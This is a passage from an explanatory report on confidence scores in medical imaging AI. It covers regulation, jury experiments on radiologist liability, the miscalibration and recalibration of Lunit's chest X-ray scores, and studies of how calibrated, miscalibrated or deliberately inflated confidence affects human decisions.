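A developer who wants to tell radiologists how suspicious a lesion looks could apply under a different category, for software that characterizes lesions suspected of being cancer. The definition in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* includes giving the user information about the lesion but doesn't specify the form of that information. A product's purpose can therefore influence its display. A triage tool, for example, needs only a flag, because its purpose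 is to change the order of the radiologist's work.

The triage regulation requires the labelling to describe situations in which the software may fail and to report its accuracy with confidence intervals. IDx-DR's rules also require confidence intervals. But these intervals describe uncertainty about average performance. IDx-DR's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) was 87.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.9% to 92.9%. A doctor can't work out from this range how likely a particular patient is to have retinopathy.

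### European rules on interpreting the output

The EU AI Act imposes a more general duty of transparency. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for "deployers", such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the text reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, the instructions must also describe the human oversight measures that Article 14 calls for, including technical measures that help users interpret the output.

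A calibrated probability is an obvious way to help users interpret a result of "present". But Article 13 requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and a developer could argue that outlines, a manual and training are enough. To require a score, a regulator would have to show that users could not interpret the output properly without one.

Developers of medical devices also have until August 2, 2028, before this duty applies to them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, set this new date for high-risk AI in regulated products, as the law firm CMS explains. Stand-alone high-risk systems in other fields, such as employment and education, have until December 2, 2027.

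The duty may never apply to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate change that would keep AI medical devices within the scope of the AI Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). The Commission could still adopt specific rules for them later. The July regulation did not make this change. Under the deal behind it, medical technologies stay subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations, according to the trade association MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*.

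### What an overruled score could do in court

LungX's staff stressed that the radiologist, not the software, was responsible for the diagnosis. A radiologist might therefore prefer not to have a record of every probability they overruled. If the software gives a brain scan a score of 84% for bleeding, the radiologist reports a normal scan, and the patient turns out to have a bleed, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the score.

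Hiding the percentage would not remove the radiologist's legal risk, because the lawyer could still show the jury that the software had reported a bleed. Hiding it would help the radiologist most when the score was just below the threshold. With a threshold of 50, a score of 47 is reported as "absent", which seems to support the radiologist, whereas "47%" looks like a warning they ignored. But if the score was 53, the radiologist would be better off with the number on record, since 53% is far from certain. The software may also store scores that it does not display, and a lawyer could ask for them.

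Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors react to AI in such cases, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, in groups of 652 and 682, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes. Participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the case:

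- The radiologist used no AI.
- The AI also missed the abnormality.
- The AI found the abnormality.
- The AI also missed it, and participants learned its false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong.
- The AI found it, and participants learned its false discovery rate, the share of its positive results that are wrong.

Participants more often held the radiologist liable for missing an abnormality when the AI had found it than when the AI had missed it too, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells radiology AI. The figures were 72.9% and 50.0% in the brain bleed case, and 78.7% and 63.5% in the cancer case.

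An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that participants were as likely to side with the radiologist when the AI had made the same mistake as when there was no AI. A radiologist who cared only about lawsuits would have reason to avoid the software, or to go along with its positive results even when they seemed wrong.

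When the AI had flagged a bleed that the radiologist missed, telling participants that half of the AI's positive results were wrong reduced the share who held the radiologist liable from 72.9% to 48.8%. This cancelled the entire increase in liability caused by the AI's disagreement with the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, disclosing its false omission rate reduced the share from half to one-third, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

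These differences are large enough to take seriously. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 130 people read each version of the brain bleed case, which gives each percentage a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. But participants only read a short description, while jurors at a trial would hear lawyers argue about the error rate and would discuss the case with each other. The 50% false discovery rate also favours the defence. Publishing the error rate would help the radiologist much less if the software were usually right when it flagged a bleed.

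*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment, varied the radiologist's behaviour. The 282 participants read about the same hypothetical case as in the team's earlier work, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that the study points to one possible solution, which is for radiologists to interpret each image twice, first without the AI and then with it. This would take more of the radiologist's time, but it would also record the decision made without the AI, which researchers need to measure overreliance and underreliance.

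### An error rate is not a score for the case

Participants in these experiments learned how often the AI's positive or negative results were wrong in general. None of the five versions in the first experiment included how certain the AI was about the particular patient's scan, so the results are evidence about overruling a label and only indirect evidence about overruling a score.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. An AI flags 100 brain scans, and 50 of those patients have a bleed, so its false discovery rate is 50%.

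| Score | Flagged scans | Scans with a bleed | Share with a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Just above the threshold | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| All flagged scans | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Flags in the top row are right nine times out of ten, while those in the second row are usually wrong. If jurors hear only the overall error rate, a radiologist who overruled a top-row flag has the same defence as one who overruled a second-row flag. A calibrated score would make the first radiologist's decision harder to defend and the second's easier.

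The share of positive results that are wrong also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In IDx-DR's trial, about 24% of patients had the disease, and 27% of the positive results were wrong. In a clinic where 10% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) would produce about 87 correct and 94 wrong positive results per 1,000 patients, so 52% would be wrong. A lawyer who quoted the trial's 27% in a case from that clinic would make the software seem more reliable than it was there, and would make a doctor who overruled it seem more careless.

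## Lunit's chest X-ray score: a percentage that was not a calibrated probability

A change in how common a disease is can make a displayed percentage wrong, just as it changes the share of positive results that are wrong. Lunit's INSIGHT CXR prints a percentage beside the abnormalities it marks on a chest X-ray, and Lunit describes the product in a website caption as marking the "location and probability" of a finding. Researchers who use it often describe the number the same way. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray* defines the number as the probability that the X-ray contains a malignant nodule or mass, consolidation or pneumothorax. In July 2026, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* still called it an estimate of likelihood. But when a team in Seoul tested an early version, the scores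 were too high.

### The test on 1,135 emergency patients

*Automated identification of chest radiographs with referable abnormality with deep learning* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a commercial model on the X-rays of 1,135 consecutive patients from the researchers' emergency department. The model ranked patients very well (AUC 0.949) but tended to overestimate the likelihood of an abnormality.

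The model was almost certainly Lunit's. Ridley reports in *AI may help improve sensitivity of ED chest x-ray reads* that Hwang's team had already used version 4.7.2 of Lunit's software on 1,135 consecutive patients who came to the same department between January and March 2017. *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, from the same hospital, names Lunit's product and mentions an earlier study of its calibration that included some of the same patients. Lunit also lists the paper by Hwang and colleagues among its publications.

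The scores differed from the observed frequencies by 6.9 percentage points on average and by 17.9 points at worst. An error of 17.9 points could mean, for example, that only about 42% of patients given a score of 60% had an abnormality.

The team then tried eight ways of correcting the scores. They fitted each correction to 681 randomly chosen X-rays, tested it on the other 454, and repeated this 1,000 times with new random splits.

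| Measure | Original scores | After recalibration (range) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average calibration error | 6.9 points | 1.5 to 3.6 points | All eight methods significantly better |
| Maximum calibration error | 17.9 points | 5.7 to 17.2 points | Five methods significantly better |
| Spiegelhalter's Z (absolute value) | 2.349 | 0.809 to 4.439 | One method significantly better |
| AUC | 0.949 | 0.909 to 0.949 | Six methods preserved discrimination |

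Spiegelhalter's Z tests whether the errors are larger than chance would produce, and an absolute value above 1.96 usually indicates miscalibration. The original scores failed this test. Only one of the eight correction methods significantly improved the result, and at least one made it worse, so a hospital can't pick a method at random. The conditions were also favourable, because the X-rays used to fit and test the corrections came from the same department in the same three months.

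### Why scores drift from true frequencies

Developers often collect extra images of disease because a random sample would contain too few examples of rare conditions. A model trained on these images also learns their high rate of disease. Suppose half the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and a score of 80% is calibrated for them. A hospital then uses the model on a group in which only one in ten patients has pneumonia.

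| | Training data | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 500 | 100 |
| Of these, patients who score 80% | 200 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Patients without pneumonia | 500 | 900 |
| Of these, patients who score 80% | 50 (10%) | 90 (10%) |
| Share of patients scoring 80% who have pneumonia | 200 / 250 = 80% | 40 / 130 = 31% |

The model scores each X-ray as before. People with pneumonia are still four times as likely as people without it to score 80%, but a much larger share of patients now don't have it. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The odds after seeing the score are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is 4 here. That gives odds of 1 × 4 = 4 in the training data, a probability of 80%, and 1/9 × 4 = 0.44 in the new hospital, a probability of 31%.

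Subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct them all. In the same hospital, a score of 50% would correspond to a probability of 10%, a score of 95% to 68%, and a score of 99% to 92%.

A similar change occurred with a real model that detects cardiac amyloidosis (deposits of abnormal protein in the heart) on ultrasound. According to *Cardiac amyloidosis detection from a single echocardiographic video clip*, 96.8% of positive results in the training data were correct. In a second data set, where 1% of patients had the disease, the developers recalibrated the model and lowered the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.06. Sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, but only 24% of positive results were correct.

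Some developers keep the mix of patients unchanged but give the rare class more weight during training. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia and each of those counts nine times, the network learns as if half the patients were ill, and its scores are too high for the same reason as in the table. *Attention-based neural networks for clinical prediction modelling on electronic health records* reports that models trained with such weights overestimated risk until they were recalibrated.

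Training can miscalibrate a network even if disease is equally common everywhere. It usually minimizes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so a network that already separates the training images correctly can keep reducing the penalty by making its probabilities more extreme. It makes more mistakes on new images, so its confidence there is often too high. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It* (2026) describes modern networks as often miscalibrated and notes that reweighting the classes shifts their probabilities further.

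Hwang and colleagues' error figures do not show how much each cause contributed to Lunit's overestimate. The main cause may not have been an unfamiliar hospital. Lunit developed a later version on 146,717 X-rays from Seoul National University Hospital, where Hwang works. If the version his team tested was also trained on that hospital's images, it overestimated even on X-rays from a fairly familiar source.

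### Fitting a curve to local outcomes

A common way to recalibrate is to fit a logistic curve, a method called Platt scaling. If *s* is the software's score as a number between 0 and 1, the corrected probability *q* is

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)))).

The hospital collects scores for patients whose true diagnosis it knows, and a statistician chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit those outcomes. The network stays the same. Changing *a* moves all the probabilities up or down. Setting *b* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. In the pneumonia example, *b* is 1 and *a* is −ln 9, or about −2.2, which turns 80% into 31%.

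As long as *b* is positive, a patient with a higher score also gets a higher corrected probability, so the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. Some other methods can lose part of the ranking. Histogram binning, for example, creates ties by sorting scores into groups and giving everyone in a group the same probability.

Temperature scaling is simpler and adjusts only *b*. It can make a network's scores less extreme, but with two classes it leaves a score of 50% at 50%, when the correct probability in the example is 10%. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested recalibration on 30 medical image classification tasks, simulating hospitals where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew as the mix of patients moved away from the development data,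 and temperature scaling did not fully correct it. Fitting both terms, with the development images weighted to match the new hospital, kept the error close to zero.

The method needs only an estimate of how common the disease is locally, not newly labelled images, and it still worked when that estimate was somewhat wrong. But the simulated hospitals were subsets of the original data, so the disease looked the same in all of them. A real hospital may have different machines and patients with milder or more advanced disease.

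Mammography models did much worse when moved between countries. Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026), in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, trained five research models on American images and tested them on Chinese, Indian and British ones. AUC fell by between 0.165 and 0.320. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.05, and they concluded that hospitals need to recalibrate with their own labelled cases. This is slightly unfair to recalibration without labels, because the share of images with cancer ranged from 16% to 70% across the four collections and temperature scaling can't correct for that. The loss of AUC is a more serious problem, because a logistic curve can make the percentages right on average but can't restore the model's ability to distinguish patients with cancer from those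 without.

Calibration does not always drift. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* reports stable calibration at a second hospital for a model that detects weakly pumping hearts on chest CT scans. Its evidence is a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.117. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination and giving every patient the average risk of 17% would have scored 0.144.

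### What recalibration costs a hospital

A hospital that fits its own curve needs patients with known diagnoses, and for rare findings it must collect many X-rays to get enough positive cases. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends testing a model on at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without it, half the minimum mentioned in section one. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 2.5% of outpatients' X-rays at a large European university hospital showed a pneumothorax. At that rate, a hospital would need about 4,000 outpatient X-rays to get 100 that show one. Each finding needs its own curve, and somebody has to establish whether each patient has the finding, ideally from a CT scan rather than from the X-ray that the software scored.

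The hospital must repeat the check when the software, the X-ray machines or the patients change. AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* describes an update to a program that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. The new version gave systematically lower scores than the old one, and radiologists preferred the old one in most cases. Those scores measure an amount of calcium rather than a probability, but an update could also shift a probability, and a curve fitted to the old version would then be wrong.

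### Nothing below 15%

By default, Lunit's software shows a percentage only if it reaches 15%, a cutoff the company chose because it gave 95% sensitivity in internal tests. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* explains that the marked region, like the score, appears on the image only above that level. Radiologists can therefore tell a 16% from a 90%, but they can't tell whether an X-ray with no marks scored 1% or 14%.

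How much useful information this hides depends on the score's calibration. If 14% were a calibrated probability of pneumonia, it would be above the 10% treatment threshold of patient A, the patient with a weak immune system in the LungX section, but the doctor would see nothing. If the score were as inflated as in the pneumonia example, 14% would correspond to an actual probability of about 2%, and leaving it out would do little harm.

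A hospital that recalibrates the scores also has to move the cutoff. In the example, an original score of 15% becomes about 2%. If the hospital corrected the scores but kept the cutoff at 15%, the software would stop showing every finding that used to score between 15% and 61%. It would then miss many more cases, even though the ranking would be as good as before.

A fixed cutoff can also suit some patients better than others. Rudolph and colleagues tested a different chest X-ray system and found that, at its default threshold, it detected 76.3% of pleural effusions in inpatients but only 46.8% in outpatients. A lower threshold raised the outpatient figure to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of outpatients' X-rays that the system marked from 10.6% to 44.0%. For nodules in inpatients, a higher threshold improved accuracy from 69.5% to 82.5% without reducing sensitivity.

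The scores below Lunit's cutoff still exist. *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* used scores extracted from the AI server at a hospital that ran the software on all its chest X-rays. A hospital with such access could check calibration across the whole scale.

### Withhold the number or correct it?

The best argument for withholding a miscalibrated score is that a percentage suggests someone has measured how often such patients have the finding, whereas the word "present" at least does not. An inflated score can lead a doctor to treat patients who would be better off without treatment, as in the LungX section.

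*Methods of Visualizing the Results* argues that readers should also review low-confidence findings, because Lunit's confidence does not properly reflect probability. It suggests that readers may be less likely to neglect these findings if they are marked with a plain outline rather than a pale blue patch on a heat map. This argument is hard to reconcile with the calibration result. If the software overestimates probability, a low score is a reason to worry less, unless the software underestimates at the low end of the scale.

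Developers and hospitals can often correct a miscalibrated score. In *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) warn that a predicted risk of 90% can be far from the actual risk. They recalibrated the output of a model that predicts death after a heart attack, so that clinicians could read it as a likelihood.

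Hiding the number doesn't repair anything either. The software still compares the same inflated score with a threshold to decide whether to print "present", and the doctor still has to guess what that word means in their own hospital. So miscalibration is a good reason to withhold a percentage until someone has checked it locally, but a poor reason to withhold it for good. A small hospital that can't afford the check may have to wait for the developer to do it. (Whether people decide worse with a wrong number than with none is a separate question, which experiments outside medicine have tested.)

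### Different patients, different machines

Even a curve fitted to local patients can be wrong for some of them. Rudolph and colleagues estimated that 12.5% of inpatients' X-rays showed a pneumothorax, five times the outpatient rate. If the hospital fitted one curve to everyone, a corrected score of 30% would mean about 35% for an inpatient and 9% for an outpatient, assuming that a pneumothorax looks the same in both groups. (The outpatient rate rests on a sample of 200 X-rays, so the 9% is rough.)

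The same score can also mean different things on different X-ray machines. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, studied three AI systems on Swedish screening images. They use "calibration" to mean choosing the threshold, not matching scores to frequencies. Thresholds chosen on images from Philips machines reduced cancer detection by 13% to 33% on images from GE machines. Thresholds chosen on GE images increased detection on Philips images by 11% to 33%, but also increased false positives by 63% to 442%.

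*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that nearly all the research models it tested detected pneumothorax better on X-rays that showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. Patients without a drain are the ones who still need a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) tested MedCLIP's calibration and found the model overconfident, though slightly less so for patients with a drain. It found no difference between men and women, and calibration was worst in a group with very few positive cases.

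There is less evidence about products in use, and it mostly concerns accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no notable differences between the AI and the first human reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. That is reassuring about sensitivity and specificity, but the same score can still mean a different risk in different groups if cancer is more common in one than another.

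*Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* reports the number of cancers by score among 212 biopsied lesions, which is the closest it comes to a calibration check. Of the 50 lesions that scored 75 or more, 20 (40%) were malignant. Radiologists had already judged all 212 suspicious enough to biopsy, so the malignant share at those scores would probably be much lower among all women screened. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, almost 90% of the mammograms with scores in the top 5% showed no cancer.

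Lunit's current users can't simply apply the 2020 correction. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* evaluated a later version that gives separate scores for ten abnormalities, including collapsed lung tissue and an enlarged heart. Each score could be too high, too low or about right, so a hospital would have to check them one by one.

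## Does accurate calibration help? Experiments and theorems outside the clinic

Checking confidence scores against local outcomes is worth doing only if people decide better with accurate scores than with inaccurate ones, or with none. Most direct tests of this have used lay people and everyday tasks, such as guessing incomes or naming cities.

### Following the score without deciding better

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, each time making their own prediction before choosing whether to keep it or use the model's. Half of them also saw well-calibrated figures for how many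 times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

Participants who didn't see the model's confidence score switched to its prediction about equally often whether the score was high or low. Those who saw the score switched more often when it was above 80% and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. This was true even of participants who had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it.

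But their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, even when its confidence was low. If a model is right in 55% of its least certain cases and the user in 52%, a user who relies on their own judgment instead of the model's in those cases gets 3 more wrong in every 100.

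Zhang and colleagues suggest that the score would help more if the user knew things the model did not. They tried to create this situation by removing marital status from the model's data and telling some participants about it, but this made no significant difference to how often people used the model. The test was weak because the model was almost as accurate without marital status (83%) as with it (84%). With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from showing the score.

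### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

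The researchers called a confidence label calibrated if it was "high" on right advice or "low" on wrong advice. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones ("high" on wrong advice or "low" on right advice), and the other five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers on the calibrated puzzles, but by only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

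| Confidence label on the advice | Appropriate reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Perceived usefulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.25 | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.27 | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Appropriate reliance is the share of decisions in which people used the advice well, by the researchers' definition. Automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. Conservatism bias compares how often people with a wrong answer rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. A value of 1 on either bias measure means the two outcomes were equally common.

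Underconfidence was the most harmful. People who had started with a wrong answer rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted it when its confidence was labelled "low". Overconfidence made people more likely to abandon a correct answer. Participants rated high-confidence advice as much more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87), but rated advice with justified confidence as only slightly more useful than advice with unjustified confidence (2.21 compared with 2.09). A hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors which they found most useful might therefore choose the one that showed the highest confidence.

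The 20-point gain is a poor estimate of what recalibrating a product would achieve, because Fregosi and colleagues call a puzzle "calibrated" only if the AI's confidence is high when its answer is right or low when its answer is wrong. No real score can meet that standard in every case. Even when a score of 80% matches the observed frequency, the AI is wrong in one case out of five, and they would count each of those cases as miscalibrated. Everyone also saw both kinds of puzzle, in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles themselves.

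In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 126 people to one of three versions of an AI that named the city in a photograph. All three versions were right 70% of the time and differed only in the confidence they displayed.

| Average confidence displayed | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
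| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of 10 points in either direction therefore removed roughly 40% of the benefit of the advice. A 10-point error is not much larger than the average error of 6.9 points that Hwang's team found in the scores of a chest X-ray product. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI noticed that it was underconfident. Neither group's trust ratings differed significantly from those of people who saw accurate scores, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

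In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or accurate, and gave them feedback while they practised. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more good advice, so their results did not significantly improve. A warning in the manual that scores tend to be too high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting them.

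Everyone in these two studies saw some kind of confidence rating, so neither can show whether a wrong number is worse than none. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) included people who saw no rating in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*. They asked 135 people to identify objects in distorted photographs with help from one of three classifiers. About half saw the classifier's confidence in all 16 possible answers, shown as shades of green, and the others saw only its top choice.

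Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier but lowered them by 23% with the least accurate, where people also switched answers more often. The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its scores misled people, though they can't separate this from the effect of its low accuracy. The result supports hiding a percentage like Lunit's until someone has checked it, and showing it afterwards.

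### When a calibrated score conflicts with the user's own confidence

Calibration alone does not guarantee the best decisions, even in theory. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, consider a user who combines the AI's confidence score with their own confidence. They assume that a rational user is consistent, so a doctor who would treat a patient at one pair of confidence levels would also treat if either level were higher. They prove that in some situations no consistent doctor can make the best decisions, even though the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence rises with the true frequency of disease.

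In an example adapted from their proof, a doctor sees 600 patients who may have pneumonia. The table shows how many in each group of 100 have it. Empty cells contain no patients.

| Doctor's own confidence | AI score 40% | AI score 50% | AI score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 | | |
| Medium | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | |
| High | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients who score 40%, 120 have pneumonia, as do 100 of the 200 who score 50% and 80 of the 100 who score 80%. The doctor's confidence is sensible too, since the share of patients with pneumonia rises with it, from 20% to 50% to 60%.

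Suppose that treating a healthy patient is as bad as missing a sick one. The best policy is to treat only the three groups in which 80 of 100 patients are ill, which is right for 480 of the 600. But among patients who score 50%, the doctor would have to treat those they are moderately confident about and send home those they are highly confident about, which no sensible doctor would do. The best consistent policy also treats the group with high confidence and a score of 50%, and is right for 420 patients. That is still more than the 360 that either the doctor or the AI would get right alone.

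The 50% figure is an average over two very different groups. This could happen if, for example, fluid from heart failure often looked like pneumonia to this doctor and got a middling score from the software. The example is contrived, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez say of theirs, but a single reversal of this kind is enough to make the best policy unattainable. The reversal can occur even if the AI's score is the true probability given everything in the image, because the doctor also knows things that are not in the image.

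They call a score aligned if it has no such reversals, meaning that the true frequency of disease never falls when the AI's score or the doctor's confidence rises. With perfect alignment, some consistent policy is always the best possible. If reversals are small, so is the loss. When a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the loss is at most 2.5*α*, where *α* is the alignment error (roughly, the size of the largest reversal). An error of 0.02 therefore means at most 5 fewer right decisions in 100.

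Multicalibration is one way to achieve alignment. Here it means calibrating the score separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. In the example, the software would replace a score of 50% with 80% when the doctor's confidence is medium and with 20% when it is high. A doctor who followed the new scores would be right for all 480 patients.

This would be awkward in a hospital. Doctors would have to state their confidence before seeing the score, and the hospital would need enough confirmed diagnoses to fit a separate correction for each level of confidence. Two doctors could also see different percentages for the same X-ray, which would be hard to explain in a patient's record.

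The evidence that alignment matters in practice is mixed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions that 471 people made in four tasks. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone in only one task, the one with the best alignment. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and the researchers advise caution.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's estimate of the probability of red and could change their guess. The estimates were perfectly calibrated in the three main groups of about 100 players. The researchers varied the alignment by choosing which cards players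 saw, so that in the worst-aligned group the cards tended to mislead players when the AI's estimate was also off.

When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end up with the best guess than those in the worst-aligned group. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but with multicalibrated estimates. Multicalibration improved results by only about 2 points, although it cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12.

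The theorem may not explain much of the 15-point difference. The researchers calculated how well a perfectly consistent player could have done in each group, and the results barely differed. Real players differed much more, so most were falling short of what consistent play allowed. Better alignment may have helped mainly by making the AI's estimates easier to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) gives this idea some theoretical support by proving that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best policy more efficiently.

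### Inflating the score on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a developer could compensate by making the AI seem more certain than it is. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants marked their answer and certainty on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider and could then move their mark. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

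After receiving advice, people moved their mark only about half the time, ranging from 35% for sarcasm to 56% for cities. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and another to predict how far they would move their mark. They then searched for the distortion of the displayed confidence that would lead these simulated people to the best final answers. It never changes the recommended answer. If *s* is the original score, the distortion multiplies the size of its log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), by a constant *α* and then adds a constant *β*. With *α* and *β* both set to 1, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%.

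In a test with 50 new American participants per task, inflated confidence improved accuracy in nearly all the tasks. In Britain, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The gains were largest where the advice was best. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right only 64% of the time, so almost anything that pushed people towards the advice would have helped.

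That probably explains much of the conflict with Li and colleagues, who found that inflated scores made people less accurate. Their AI was right only 70% of the time, so more of the extra advice that people accepted was wrong. Inflating scores relies on the AI being much better than its users, and a developer who sells the same product to specialists and junior doctors can't assume that for both.

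Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that the display can mislead users, and say that their method is not suitable for practical use. In medicine, it would also do harm that an accuracy test can't detect. The distortion lowers scores that are below 50%, so with the constants above, an 8% chance of cancer would appear as 3%. The label would still be "benign", but a doctor who would have ordered a biopsy at 8% might not at 3%.

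Inflation might also stop working once users got to know the system. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged from an AI's displayed confidence whether its answer was right, and found out after each judgement. Over 50 rounds, people with an overconfident AI learned to discount its inflated scores. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 87%, about the same as that of people with an ordinary AI (86%). A developer who wanted to keep influencing them would have to inflate the scores further. But when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never properly adapted.

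Underconfident AI scores may also be useful in training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time and were then tested without it. Those who had seen the AI's original, underconfident scores became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 on a scale where 0 is perfect. Those who had seen accurate scores, most of which were close to 0% or 100%, did not improve, and nor did those who had seen only labels.

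The novices had learned to be less certain in general, not which cells were difficult, and they did not become more accurate than the other groups. The researchers oppose secretly misreporting uncertainty and want the calibrated probability to remain available alongside any version adjusted for teaching. The same condition seems reasonable for inflated scores, but a user who can see the calibrated score has little reason to look at the inflated one.

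### What carries over to physicians

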